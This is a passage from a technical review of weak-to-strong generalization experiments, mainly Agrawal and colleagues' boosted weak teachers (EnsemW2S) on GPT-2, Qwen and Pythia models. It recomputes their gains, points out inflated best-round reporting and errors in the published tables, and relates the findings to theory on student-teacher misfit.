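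The helper in this experiment is an untrained copy of the student. This setup is acceptable for science facts, but it assumes the strong model's help is honest and accurate, which people supervising a more capable system may be unable to check.

### Ten rounds of AdaBoost

Agrawal and colleagues used four sizes of GPT-2 as teachers. Their students were the larger GPT-2 models and Qwen1.5-1.8B. Qwen is about the size of GPT-2 XL but much better at the task, scoring 84.2% to GPT-2 XL's 70.7% when trained on true labels. After each round of boosting, the teachers trained so far labelled the student's half of the data, and a new student trained on those labels. Each teacher-student pair has one baseline student, trained on a single teacher's labels, and nine boosted ones.

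The table gives the students' accuracy on the random split. The averages are calculated from the published scores for each round.

| Teacher | Student | One teacher | Average of rounds 2–10 | Round 10 | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 59.0% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Large | 59.1% | 64.4% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 66.3% |
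| GPT-2 | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 64.6% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | 62.6% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL | 65.5% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 72.2% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | 68.2% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-2 Large | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 74.9% | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 73.3% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 76.1% |

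The headline gain of "up to 14%" comes from the pair of GPT-2 and Qwen. The student's accuracy rose from 64.6% with one teacher to 73.4% in the sixth round, a gain of 8.8 percentage points, or 13.6% in relative terms. The teachers' own accuracy rose much less, from 60.2% to 61.3%. In the second round it fell to 59.9%, but the student still gained 3.7 points. One possible reason is that the baseline student had an unlucky training run.

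Agrawal and colleagues also report an average improvement of 6.52% on the random split. This is again a relative gain at the best round, since calculating it that way from the table gives almost the same figure (6.7%). The average gain at the best round is 4.3 percentage points.

### Choosing the best round

Agrawal and colleagues charted the round with the most accurate student. This choice inflates the gain, because a student's score depends partly on luck, such as the order of the training examples, and the highest of nine scores is usually a lucky one.

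For GPT-2 and Qwen, the nine boosted students averaged 71.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If every round were equally good and the differences were normally distributed noise, the best of nine would be 2.1 points above the mean on average. The actual best was 2.3 points above it, so there is little reason to think six rounds are better than five or seven for this pair. A fairer estimate of the gain from boosting is 6.5 points, which is still large.

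Across all ten pairs, the average gain is 4.3 points at the best round, 2.7 at a typical round and 3.0 at the last. The difference is clearest with the GPT-2 Large teachers, where the Qwen student gained 1.7 points at the best round, but the average boosted student was 0.8 points worse than the baseline.

In practice, nobody could choose the round this way, because it requires the correct answers to the questions used to score the students. A researcher could fix the number of rounds in advance or choose it on a separate labelled validation set, as Agrawal and colleagues did in later question-answering experiments.

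The first version of the paper also states that every round from the second onwards beat the baseline, but its tables contradict this. On the random split, 10 of the 90 boosted students scored below their baseline and one matched it. The other 79 did better, which is encouraging, but these results aren't independent. All nine boosted students in a pair share one baseline, so a single unlucky baseline run makes all of them look good. Several pairs also use the same set of teachers.

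The tables have no error bars. In the 2025 revision, Agrawal and colleagues added a chart that pools three runs with different random seeds, but they repeated the headline numbers and left out the scores for each round.

### Comparing the two studies

Both studies used a GPT-2 teacher with GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL as students, so we can compare their results after three rounds of AdaBoost. The teachers barely improved in either study, gaining 0.1 points in Sang and colleagues' experiment and 0.4 in Agrawal and colleagues'. But the students lost 0.1 to 0.9 points in the first experiment and gained 0.8 to 2.9 in the second.

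The baselines differ by more than this. A single GPT-2 teacher scored 61.0% in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments and 66.1% or 68.5% in Sang and colleagues' two experiments. Even at their best rounds, Agrawal and colleagues' boosted students scored 64.1%, 65.7% and 66.3%, lower than the corresponding single-teacher students in both of Sang and colleagues' experiments.

Part of the gap could come from different test questions, amounts of training data or training procedures. Sang and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy no longer improved, whereas Agrawal and colleagues trained every model for three passes through the data. It is unclear which difference matters most, but tuning a single teacher better might yield as large a gain as ten rounds of boosting did. Running AdaBoost on the stronger baseline for more than three rounds would show whether the students still benefit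 from boosting.

### A PGR above 100%

Agrawal and colleagues highlight that when GPT-2 Medium teaches GPT-2 Large, PGR exceeds 100%, meaning that the student outperforms the oracle. They describe this as the ambitious aim of weak-to-strong training. But the teacher scored 65.3% and the oracle 68.1%, so the whole gap is only 2.8 points. The best student scored 68.5%:

PGR = (68.5 − 65.3) / (68.1 − 65.3) = 3.2 / 2.8 = 114%

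The student beat the oracle by 0.4 points, which would be eight answers on a test set of 2,000. Because the gap between the weak teacher and the oracle is small, each point of student accuracy changes PGR by 36 percentage points. The baseline student's accuracy of 62.6% gives a PGR of −96%, and the tenth-round student's 66.6% gives 46%.

The oracle's score is also uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large models on true labels from the other half of the data, to use as teachers, and these scored 67.3% and 66.4%. The same student would have a PGR of 160% if the oracle had scored 67.3%, and 291% if it had scored 66.4%. Matching a GPT-2 Large trained on true labels is a good result for the student, but it is far from full recovery of a strong model's abilities, because the strong model here is hardly better than its teacher.

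PGR is more useful for GPT-2 and Qwen, where the gap is 24 points, so one point of student accuracy changes PGR by only about 4 percentage points. The student recovers 18% of the gap with one teacher, compared with 45% for the average boosted student and 55% at the best round.

### Teachers below chance on hard questions

The easy-to-hard results were much worse. Single teachers scored about 36% to 46% on the hard questions, because Agrawal and colleagues had selected these questions based on GPT-2's mistakes.

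Suppose GPT-2 gets 61% of all questions right, and the harder half of the dataset contains all of its mistakes. It then missed 39 of every 50 hard questions, an accuracy of 22%. A newly trained GPT-2 won't repeat every mistake, so it should score somewhat higher. If the original mistakes had been due to chance, it would score 61% on the hard questions too. The actual result of about 36% suggests that many of GPT-2's mistakes are systematic. Larger teachers share fewer of them and score closer to 50%.

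The table shows the results for Qwen students. Their oracle scored about 76%.

| Teacher | One teacher | Ten boosted teachers | Student of one teacher | Student of ten teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 36.4% | 36.4% | 40.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 38.8% | 44.7% | 43.5% | 48.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 45.9% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 46.3% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 51.9% |

After ten rounds of boosting, the GPT-2 teachers performed the same as at the start. All nine of their boosted Qwen students and all nine of their boosted GPT-2 XL students did worse than the baseline students. Boosting helped most with GPT-2 Medium teachers, which gained 5.9 points, while their Qwen student gained 4.8. The student's gain doesn't depend on picking a good round, because every boosted Qwen student beat the baseline, by 3.8 points on average. With GPT-2 Medium teachers, boosting also improved GPT-2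 Large students by 1.4 points on average, but it didn't help GPT-2 XL students.

Across all ten pairs, boosted students gained an average of 0.3 points, and 47 of the 90 scored below their baseline. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of 3% on this split, which is again a relative gain at the best round.

Even the improvement for GPT-2 Medium may not mean that the teachers learned anything about hard questions. Random noise makes labels more accurate when they are worse than chance. Replacing half of the single GPT-2 Medium teacher's labels with coin flips would raise their accuracy from 38.8% to 44.4%, almost exactly what the ten boosted teachers achieved. Boosting might have had a similar effect by making the teachers' mistakes less consistent. Comparing the boosted labels with a half-random set would help to settle this, especially if a student were trained on each set.

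In nine of the ten pairs, no student in any round reached the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. The exception was the pair with GPT-2 XL as the teacher and Qwen as the student, where students scored between 49.9% and 51.9%. PGR does not show when a student is below chance. With GPT-2 as the teacher and GPT-2 Medium as the student, the teacher scored 36.2%, the best boosted student 40.4% and the oracle 63.8%. The student's PGR is 15%, which looks like modest progress, but random guessing would have a PGR of 50%.

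The oracle results are also strange on this split. On the random split, larger GPT-2 oracles did better, rising from 66.5% for GPT-2 Medium to 70.7% for GPT-2 XL. On hard questions the order reverses, with 63.8% for GPT-2 Medium, 59.7% for GPT-2 Large and 56.1% for GPT-2 XL. This may be because the oracles learn to exploit the way the hard questions were selected. If certain wording tends to lead GPT-2 to the wrong answer, many hard questions will contain that wording, and a model trained on their true labels can learn to give the opposite answer. This would be easier for a model that resembles GPT-2. Reversing the single GPT-2 teacher's answers would score 63.8%, the same as the GPT-2 Medium oracle.

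If this is right, "hard" on this split partly means "misleading to GPT-2", and the oracle's accuracy is a poor measure of what a strong model knows about difficult science questions. People may also score below chance on questions selected because people get them wrong, but most difficult questions that need supervision aren't selected that way. Difficulty ratings from a source unrelated to the teacher, such as the school grade of each question or the error rate of human test takers, would better show whether boosted teachers can label questions beyond their training.

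## Results on question answering and mathematics

Agrawal and colleagues tested EnsemW2S, the token-level version of boosting, on multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics. With Qwen2.5 models, the student gained between one and four percentage points in every test. These results have no error bars, and some of the published figures are wrong. With the smaller Pythia models, whose results do have error bars, the average gain was 0.8 points.

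### Datasets and training

The questions come from four sources:

- ARC contains school science exam questions, mostly with four options.
- QuaRTz asks how one quantity affects another, such as whether a rougher surface means more friction, and offers two options.
- Math-mc contains multiple-choice mathematics questions that come with difficulty ratings.
- MMLU is a broad exam benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues used only its elementary, high-school and college mathematics questions, and only for testing.

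The experiments used both random and easy-to-hard splits of ARC, QuaRTz and Math-mc. For the MMLU tests, the teachers trained on the easy part of Math-mc. Boosting ran for at most five rounds.

Agrawal and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 student on both the pseudo-labels and the teachers' half of the data, with its true labels. This is sensible in practice, since those labels already exist, but it means that part of the student's accuracy comes from the true labels rather than from the teachers. They therefore also trained a student on the true labels alone. They trained the Pythia students only on pseudo-labels, as in the original OpenAI experiment.

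### Qwen2.5 results

The teachers have 3 billion parameters and the student has 7 billion. Each figure is the percentage of questions for which the model chose the right option.

| Test | One teacher | Boosted teachers | Student without pseudo-labels | Student of one teacher | Student of boosted teachers | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 54.02 | 57.04 | 56.04 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 |
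| QuaRTz, random | 81.25 | 85.20 | 83.47 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 |
| Math-mc, random | 61.74 | 64.00 | 62.90 | 62.90 | 65.00 | 65.87 |
| ARC, easy-to-hard | 43.00 | 45.76 | 45.42 | 45.39 | 46.67 | 51.19 |
| QuaRTz, easy-to-hard | 80.99 | 82.02 | 82.48 | 83.29 | 85.71 | 87.50 |
| Math-mc, easy-to-hard | 33.00 (probably wrong) | 37.00 (probably wrong) | 49.00 | 55.86 | 59.74 | 60.91 |
| MMLU elementary | 71.43 | 73.28 | 73.57 | 73.91 | 76.19 | 75.66 |
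| MMLU high school | 50.00 | 53.00 | 52.18 | 52.59 | 53.70 | 54.00 |
| MMLU college | 33.00 | 37.00 | 44.00 | 46.00 | 47.00 | 47.50 |

On the random splits, the student trained by the boosted teachers came within a point of the oracle on all three datasets. With the single teacher as the baseline, PGR rose from 0.51 to 0.87 on ARC, from 0.49 to 0.91 on QuaRTz and from 0.28 to 0.79 on Math-mc.

These PGR values include the effect of the true labels. Comparing each student with the one trained without pseudo-labels isolates the effect of the pseudo-labels. On ARC, a single teacher's pseudo-labels added 0.7 points, boosted ones added 2.7, and true labels for the same questions added 3.4. The corresponding gains were 1.5, 4.6 and 5.3 points on QuaRTz, and 0, 2.1 and 3.0 on Math-mc. Boosted pseudo-labels therefore produced 71% to 87% of the gain from true labels, compared with 0% to 28% for a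 single teacher's. This is a good result for boosting, but a one-point change in the student's score would shift these percentages by 19 to 34 percentage points.

This comparison assumes that the oracle also trained on the teachers' half of the data, which the paper doesn't state clearly. The scores suggest that it did. The two halves of a random split are interchangeable, so an oracle with true labels for only one half should score about the same as the student without pseudo-labels, but the paper's oracle scores three to five points higher.

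The easy-to-hard results vary more. On ARC, a single teacher's pseudo-labels did not help, and boosted ones added 1.3 of a possible 5.8 points. On QuaRTz, boosted pseudo-labels added 3.2 of a possible 5.0 points. On Math-mc, they added 10.7 of a possible 11.9, though a single teacher's added 6.9. The difficulty ratings for ARC and QuaRTz come from the mistakes of a small Pythia model, but those for Math-mc do not, so Math-mc may be the fairest test of labelling harder questions.

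The MMLU gains amount to very few questions. The college set has 100 test questions, the high-school set 270 and the elementary set 378. Boosting therefore gave the student one more correct answer at college level, three at high-school level and about nine at elementary level. At elementary level, the student also beat the oracle by two answers. The two smaller gains could easily reverse on a different sample of similar questions. A single run on 100 questions can't score 47.50%, so the college oracle's score must be an average over several runs or an error.

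If Agrawal and colleagues used the standard test sets for ARC (1,172 questions) and QuaRTz (784), the choice of questions alone gives those scores a standard error of up to about 1.5 points on ARC and 1.4 on QuaRTz. Comparing two students on the same questions removes some of this noise, but differences between training runs add more, and the table doesn't show how much.

Before any fine-tuning, the student scored 23.70% on the high-school questions, about what guessing gives with four options. After training on only the easy Math-mc questions with true labels, it scored 52.18%. It is unlikely to have learned that much high-school mathematics from easy questions in another dataset. The training more likely taught it to apply abilities it already had to this format, which is the original argument for why weak supervision can work. But true labels for a modest number of easy questions produced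 most of the gain, and the pseudo-labels then added at most 1.5 points.

### Errors in the published figures

The most serious error is in the main table, where the teachers' scores on hard Math-mc questions repeat the MMLU college row. The table lists 33.00% for the single teacher, but the equal-vote comparison lists 50.16%. The paper's text supports the higher figure, because it reports that boosting improved the two sizes of Qwen2.5 teacher by 3.7 and 4.34 points on these questions, and neither gain matches the four-point difference in the main table. Starting from 50.16%, the boosted teachers would score about 54%.

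PGR depends on which teacher score is used. The single teacher's student has a PGR of 0.82 if the teacher's score is 33.00%, but only 0.53 if it is 50.16%. The PGR of the boosted teachers' student changes less, from 0.96 to 0.89. The incorrect 33.00% figure therefore makes the single teacher look like a much better supervisor than it was and hides most of the benefit of boosting.

The text also understates the student's gain on hard Math-mc questions. It reports 1.17 points, but the table shows 3.88, from 55.86% to 59.74%. The boosted student and the oracle differ by 1.17 points, so the reported figure probably comes from subtracting the wrong columns. The paper's summary then gives 2.42 points, the QuaRTz result, as the largest student gain on an easy-to-hard split.

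There are smaller inconsistencies too:

- The text swaps the student's gains on elementary and high-school MMLU questions. The table shows 2.28 points for elementary and 1.11 for high school.
- The text gives teacher gains of 2.07 to 2.7 points on elementary MMLU questions, but the gain in the table is 1.85.
- The single teacher scores 43.00% on hard ARC questions in the main table and 42.92% in the equal-vote table. The gain in the text fits the lower score.

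None of these errors reverses a result, but many of the gains are only a point or two, so a copying error can be as large as the gain itself. A second posting of the revised paper by Agrawal and colleagues has the same main table, including the errors.

### Pythia results

The Pythia experiments cover 15 teacher-student pairs, with teachers of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and students of 160 million to 2.8 billion. Agrawal and colleagues ran each pair three times. The table shows representative pairs, with the standard error across runs.

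| Test | Teacher → student | One teacher | Boosted teachers | Student of one teacher | Student of boosted teachers | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz, random | 70M → 410M | 50.2 ± 0.2 | 50.5 ± 0.5 | 50.7 ± 0.3 | 52.4 ± 0.3 | 59.2 ± 0.8 |
| QuaRTz, random | 410M → 2.8B | 58.3 ± 1.1 | 59.2 ± 0.4 | 55.7 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 1.0 |
| QuaRTz, random | 1B → 1.4B | 62.0 ± 0.5 | 62.1 ± 0.4 | 58.9 ± 0.7 | 61.7 ± 0.6 | 68.6 ± 0.1 |
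| QuaRTz, easy-to-hard | 1B → 1.4B | 54.5 ± 0.7 | 53.4 ± 0.9 | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.4 | 66.7 ± 0.7 |
| ARC, random | 70M → 410M | 25.3 ± 0.1 | 25.0 ± 0.7 | 27.3 ± 0.2 | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 28.6 ± 0.1 |
| ARC, random | 1B → 1.4B | 30.4 ± 0.2 | 31.7 ± 0.6 | 30.3 ± 0.2 | 31.3 ± 0.2 | 32.7 ± 0.4 |
| ARC, easy-to-hard | 1B → 1.4B | 21.2 ± 0.7 | 21.1 ± 0.2 | 21.5 ± 0.1 | 21.5 ± 0.1 | 22.0 ± 0.2 |

Boosting did almost nothing for the 70-million-parameter teachers, which performed at about chance level both before and after. On the random split of QuaRTz, their students still gained 0.6 to 1.7 points, but none scored above 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On the random split of ARC, their students' scores changed by −0.2 to 0.5 points.

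On the random split of QuaRTz, the 1.4-billion-parameter student gained 2.8 points with the 1-billion-parameter teacher, about three times the combined standard error. The largest gain, 3.3 points, came from the 410-million-parameter teachers with the largest student. Since there are 60 comparisons, some of the biggest gains are probably partly due to luck. On the easy-to-hard split, the 1.4-billion-parameter student gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

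With boosted teachers, students gained an average of 1.4 points on the random split of QuaRTz and 0.8 on its easy-to-hard split. The average gains on ARC were 0.4 and 0.5. Of the 60 students, 56 did better, three did worse and one scored the same. This consistency is better evidence than the result for any single pair, although the results aren't independent because many pairs have the same teachers. The hard ARC questions provide little evidence either way, because ten of the 15 oracles scored below 25% on them, which is worse than guessing, despite being trained on true labels.

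Results were less encouraging on the random split of QuaRTz, where every student of a single teacher with 410 million parameters or more did worse than that teacher. After boosting, four of the six students still scored below the original single teacher. For these pairs, boosting mostly recovered accuracy lost in training on pseudo-labels, while in the original experiment students usually outperformed their teachers. The five passes through the pseudo-labels may be partly responsible, because they give students plenty of chances to memorise mistakes.

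The gains look larger in the first version of the paper, where Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.34% on the easy-to-hard split of QuaRTz. This matches the average relative gain in a table of single-run results, which is equivalent to 1.7 percentage points. Over three runs, the same 15 pairs gained an average of 0.8 points. That version's plots also used the round with the best student, which inflates the gain for the same reason as in the SciQ experiments.

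### Token accuracy and option accuracy

The tables above give option accuracy, the share of questions for which the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Agrawal and colleagues also measured token accuracy, the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly. Token accuracy can rise a lot without any improvement in option accuracy.

Suppose every question has the options "more friction" and "less friction". At first, a teacher predicts the first word correctly half the time and the second word 20% of the time, so its token accuracy is 35%. After more training, it has learned that "friction" usually comes next and gets the second word right 80% of the time, but it still gets the first word right only half the time. Its token accuracy is now 65%, but it is no better at choosing between the options because both contain "friction".

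On the easy-to-hard split of QuaRTz, boosting raised the Pythia teachers' token accuracy in all 15 pairs, but their option accuracy fell in 14. With the 410-million-parameter teachers, for example, token accuracy rose from 36.7% to 38.1% while option accuracy fell from 51.1% to 49.4%. The 15 pairs involve only five sizes of teacher, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, but they show that boosting can improve token accuracy, the quantity it targets, without producing better answers.

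Option accuracy can also rise without a change in token accuracy. Suppose a model gives the first word of the right option a probability of 2% and the first word of the wrong option 4%, but its top prediction is some third word. If further training raises the 2% to 6%, the model chooses the right option, but its top prediction is still wrong, so token accuracy doesn't change. The students' results look more like this. When the 1-billion-parameter teachers were boosted on the random split of QuaRTz, the 1.4-billion-parameter student's token accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, while its option accuracy rose by 2.8.

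In the first version, Agrawal and colleagues plotted the teachers' improvement in token accuracy and the students' improvement in option accuracy. They considered token accuracy more precise, and it is in that it registers smaller changes. But the pseudo-labels in these experiments can be listed options, so a large gain in token accuracy isn't evidence that the labels improved. The main results in the revision use option accuracy for both teachers and students.

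### Short answers without written working

"Reasoning" in these experiments means choosing the right answer from a short list. The models don't write out any working, even for mathematics. The teachers learn to predict the text of the correct option from the question, and the student learns to do the same from pseudo-labels.

Recent language models usually solve difficult mathematics problems differently, by writing a long chain of intermediate steps. A pseudo-label for such a problem would be a whole solution, possibly thousands of tokens long. The teachers would have to agree on a line of argument as well as a final answer, and a vote on each token could switch between two methods halfway through. The Math-mc and MMLU results do not show whether boosting would help there.

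### Long reasoning, code and reward models

No published work appears to test boosted weak teachers on long reasoning, code, reward modelling (training a model to score outputs) or reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and list reward modelling as future work. Several related papers from 2025 and 2026 use weak teachers on these tasks or combine models in other ways.

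Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, used several small models to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on competition mathematics and code. The student writes its own solutions, and at every token the training moves its probabilities towards those of a constructed teacher. The logits of this teacher are:

teacher = student's original logits + α × (better small model's logits − worse small model's logits)

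The subtraction cancels what the two small models have in common and keeps what makes one better than the other. The factor α controls how strongly this difference changes the student's original predictions, and isn't a boosting weight here. Unlike boosting, the method doesn't reweight data by past errors. It also gives the worse model a negative weight, whereas boosting gives every model it keeps a positive one.

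With untrained small models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the student's average on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although the small models scored only 14.9% and 1.7%. Its average on three code benchmarks rose from 57.6% to 58.8%. The mathematics average rose much more, to 51.8%, with a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning and scored 48.8%. That model is smaller than the student but was far more accurate at the start, so it isn't a weak teacher in the usual sense. The results with untrained models are more relevant. They suggest that several weak models can help a stronger one with long solutions, but not that boosting is a good way to combine them.

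Other work on reasoning uses a single weak teacher. In *SwS* (2025), a generally weaker model wrote reference answers to synthetic mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter student improved further through reinforcement learning on them. A filter removed problems on which the student and teacher consistently disagreed, since the teacher's answer might be wrong. In *Allspark* (2026), a small teacher trained by reinforcement learning took turns with a larger, unchanged student in writing a chain of reasoning, and the student gave the final answer. Accuracy improved in various settings, and the same teacher could help different students.

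Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied reinforcement learning with little data, noisy rewards or rewards that the model generates itself. Models that did well on new problems kept improving on the training reward for a long time, while models that quickly reached the maximum reward had mostly memorised the training problems. To do well under weak supervision, models first needed fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. EnsemW2S pseudo-labels for multiple-choice questions contain no such reasoning, so fine-tuning on them would probably prepare a model poorly for this kind of reinforcement learning, even if the labels were accurate.

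*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that existing weak-to-strong methods for reward models often come close to training on true labels when the test data come from the same preference dataset as the training data, but are fragile when the test data come from a different one. A trial of boosted teachers for reward modelling would need at least two datasets, because a gain on one might not carry over to another.

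The most direct evidence on adaptively combined teachers beyond short classification tasks comes from RAVEN, in which the student learns the teachers' vote weights. Jeon and colleagues tested it on medical exam questions, training the teachers on questions from India and the students on questions from the United States. The teachers had 0.5 billion parameters and the largest student had 70 billion, ten times as many as the largest student in EnsemW2S. They also tested preference alignment, with teachers trained on judgements of helpfulness and a 7-billion-parameter student that had to learn harmlessness. They report improvements over the best alternative of 57% for text classification and 33% for preference alignment. These percentages are presumably relative, so they can't be compared with the percentage points in the tables above. The teachers were trained independently from different random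 seeds, so the results support learned weights but aren't evidence for boosting.

*LLMBoost* uses boosting and tests it on commonsense and arithmetic reasoning. Each new model can access the internal states of the earlier ones and learns to correct their key tokens. This improves the ensemble itself, which is a different goal from producing pseudo-labels for a larger student.

There also appears to be no independent replication of the EnsemW2S results. The random split of QuaRTz with the 1-billion-parameter teachers and the 1.4-billion-parameter student would be a good place to start, since the models take little compute to train and the reported gain of 2.8 points is large enough to detect. Ten or more runs, with the number of teachers fixed in advance, would show whether the gain replicates.

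## Why the student's gain differs from the teachers' gain

Better pseudo-labels don't always produce a better student. In Sang and colleagues' bagging experiment, the GPT-2 teachers gained 2.8 points but the GPT-2 XL student gained nothing. Some of Agrawal and colleagues' boosted teachers gained a point or less while their students gained several. One likely reason is that students reproduce some of their teachers' errors but not others, so the student's gain depends on which errors the ensemble removes.

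### Random and shared errors

Three teachers that are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% accuracy by majority vote if their errors are independent, and stay at 70% if their errors are identical. These figures are the accuracy of the labels. The student's gain can differ because the student also does some averaging when it learns from them.

Suppose five yes-or-no questions depend on the same fact, and the student learns whichever answer most of the five labels support. If one teacher labels them with 70% accuracy and its errors are random, the student learns the right answer 83.7% of the time. If the labels come from the vote instead, the student learns it 92.9% of the time. With 101 such questions, both figures are above 99.99%. A vote that removes only random errors therefore has the same effect as extra data, and it helps little when the student already has plenty of data.

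Errors that all the teachers share don't average out. If every teacher misreads double negatives, training on more questions that contain them only reinforces the wrong rule in the student. Suppose three teachers all fail on the same 20% of questions and each independently misses an eighth of the rest. Each teacher is right 70% of the time, and their majority vote is right 76.6% of the time. A student that averages out the random errors and copies the shared ones reaches 80% whether it trains on one teacher's labels or on the vote's. Voting therefore raises the teachers' accuracy by 6.6 points without improving the student.

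Boosting is meant to reduce shared errors, which could in principle help the student without making the labels more accurate. If a single teacher's labels have patterned errors on 20% of questions and random errors on another 10%, a student that learns only the patterned errors would reach 80% accuracy. Boosted labels with 14% patterned and 16% random errors would still be 70% accurate, but the same kind of student would reach 86%.

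One teacher may learn a wrong rule from its own training sample, and its student can copy that rule even if the other teachers don't share it. An equal vote among the teachers can remove such an error, so bagging may also help a student that has plenty of data.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) studied a regression model in which the student learns from a weak teacher's labels and from data that resemble its original training. Both are biased for the new task. They proved that these biases set a lower limit on the student's remaining error, which more examples can't reduce. They considered only one teacher, so the result doesn't show whether an ensemble would reduce the bias.

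Students can also copy random errors if they train for too long. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small neural network that learns from a linear teacher. The teacher mislabels half of the examples that contain only hard-to-learn features. With enough data, the student reached almost zero test error while still disagreeing with a sizeable share of the teacher's labels. When training continued until the student fitted all the labels, its test error rose to about the teacher's level. Agrawal and colleagues' students made several passes through their data, so they may have memorised some random errors. If so, a vote that removes those errors would help more than the simple examples suggest.

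### Disagreement between student and teacher

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* connects the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher. If d is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, the main theorem is:

d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

The last term, called the misfit, measures how far the student remains from the labels it trained on. If the teacher's error is 1.0 and the misfit is 0.6, the student's error is at most 0.4. In the proof, training moves from the teacher's predictions to the closest predictions the student can represent. If the student can also represent the truth, a version of Pythagoras's theorem shows that the student ends up closer to the truth than the teacher is.

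The theorem assumes squared error, a student that finds the best possible fit, and a convex set of possible students, meaning that any mixture of two possible students is also a possible student. Training only the last linear layer of a network meets the convexity condition, but fine-tuning the whole network generally doesn't. A second theorem allows for limited data and a true function that the student can represent only approximately, but it adds error terms. These terms can matter in practice. When Charikar and colleagues predicted a chemical property of molecules, the students' errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student with the smallest value of teacher error minus misfit still had the lowest actual error.

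The theorem doesn't carry over to yes-or-no answers. It requires the gain to be at least as large as the misfit, but here the gain can never exceed the misfit, because each changed answer fixes at most one mistake. The two are equal only if every disagreement is a correction. For example, a student that disagrees with its teacher on 20% of questions might correct the teacher on 15% and introduce new mistakes on 5%, gaining 10 points, half of the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and measures misfit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between predicted probabilities. But a lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

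The theorem covers one teacher, but that teacher can be an ensemble. Suppose a vote lowers the teacher's error from 1.0 to 0.7 by removing errors that the student wouldn't have copied. The misfit then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the upper bound on the student's error stays at 0.4. Charikar and colleagues suggest that combining teachers might give a gain close to the sum of their misfits, but they leave this to future work.

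### Averaging over possible teachers

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derive a similar inequality without assuming convexity or that the student can represent the truth. They measure error by a Bregman divergence D, a family of measures that includes squared error and KL divergence:

E[D(truth, student)] ≤ E[D(truth, teacher)] − E[D(student, teacher)] + ε

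E is an average over questions and over repeated training runs of both models, so the inequality describes a typical teacher and student, not a particular pair. For squared error, the extra term is:

ε = 2 × √(student's mean squared error) × √(mean squared distance from student to average teacher)

The "average teacher" is the average of all the teachers that could have led to this student, weighted by how likely each one is. If the student matches it, ε is zero and the student's gain equals the misfit. If the student is far from it, ε can be larger than the misfit, and the inequality then doesn't guarantee a gain. Nobody can normally compute this average, so Xu and colleagues approximate it by combining several separately trained teachers. This is the only role ensembles have in the theory, which does not model boosting.

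In a simplified linear model, a very large student provably converges to the average teacher. If the student gets a quarter as many pseudo-labelled examples as the teacher has parameters, it removes three quarters of the error that varies between teachers. It removes none of the error that the teachers share.

Their language-model experiment supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on separate parts of the data, then trained students on either one copy's labels or the copies' combined labels. On Amazon product reviews, the combined labels consistently gave a lower test loss, mainly because they reduced variance, the part of the error that changes from run to run. But bias, the part that remains after averaging over runs, was much larger than variance. The advantage of combined labels was also smaller for larger students.

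Sang and colleagues' bagging results follow the same pattern, with smaller gains for larger GPT-2 students. These differences are small enough to be noise, but together the two experiments suggest that averaging similar teachers helps the largest students least, and those students matter most for weak-to-strong research. To help them, boosting would have to reduce the errors that similar teachers share.

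### Errors that the student inherits

In Li and Cai's theory, a linear student that fits its labels as closely as possible inherits only the errors it can represent, and training removes the rest. Its gain over its labels is then:

student's gain = error removed − A

A is the error the student would have if it trained on true labels. When A is zero, the gain equals the misfit, as in the earlier theorem. When A is larger than the removed error, the student has more error than the labels it trained on. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers' average squared error is always 5, but the student's error is 3 if it can't represent the large part of the teachers' error and 6 if it can.

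Knowing more about the teachers doesn't solve this. Even with the size of each teacher's error and the overlap between every pair of errors, the student's error could be anywhere from A to A plus the ensemble's full error, provided that the student's space and the remaining space both have enough dimensions. If the ensemble's error is 0.5 and A is 0.1, the student's error could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

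Adding a teacher helps if the error the student inherits from it overlaps with the error inherited from the current best combination by less than that combination's own inherited squared error. Suppose the student inherits a squared error of 1 from the first teacher and 4 from the second, and the overlap is 0.5. Although the second teacher is much worse, giving it 12.5% of the vote lowers the inherited squared error to 0.94. Adding a copy of the first teacher would leave it at 1.

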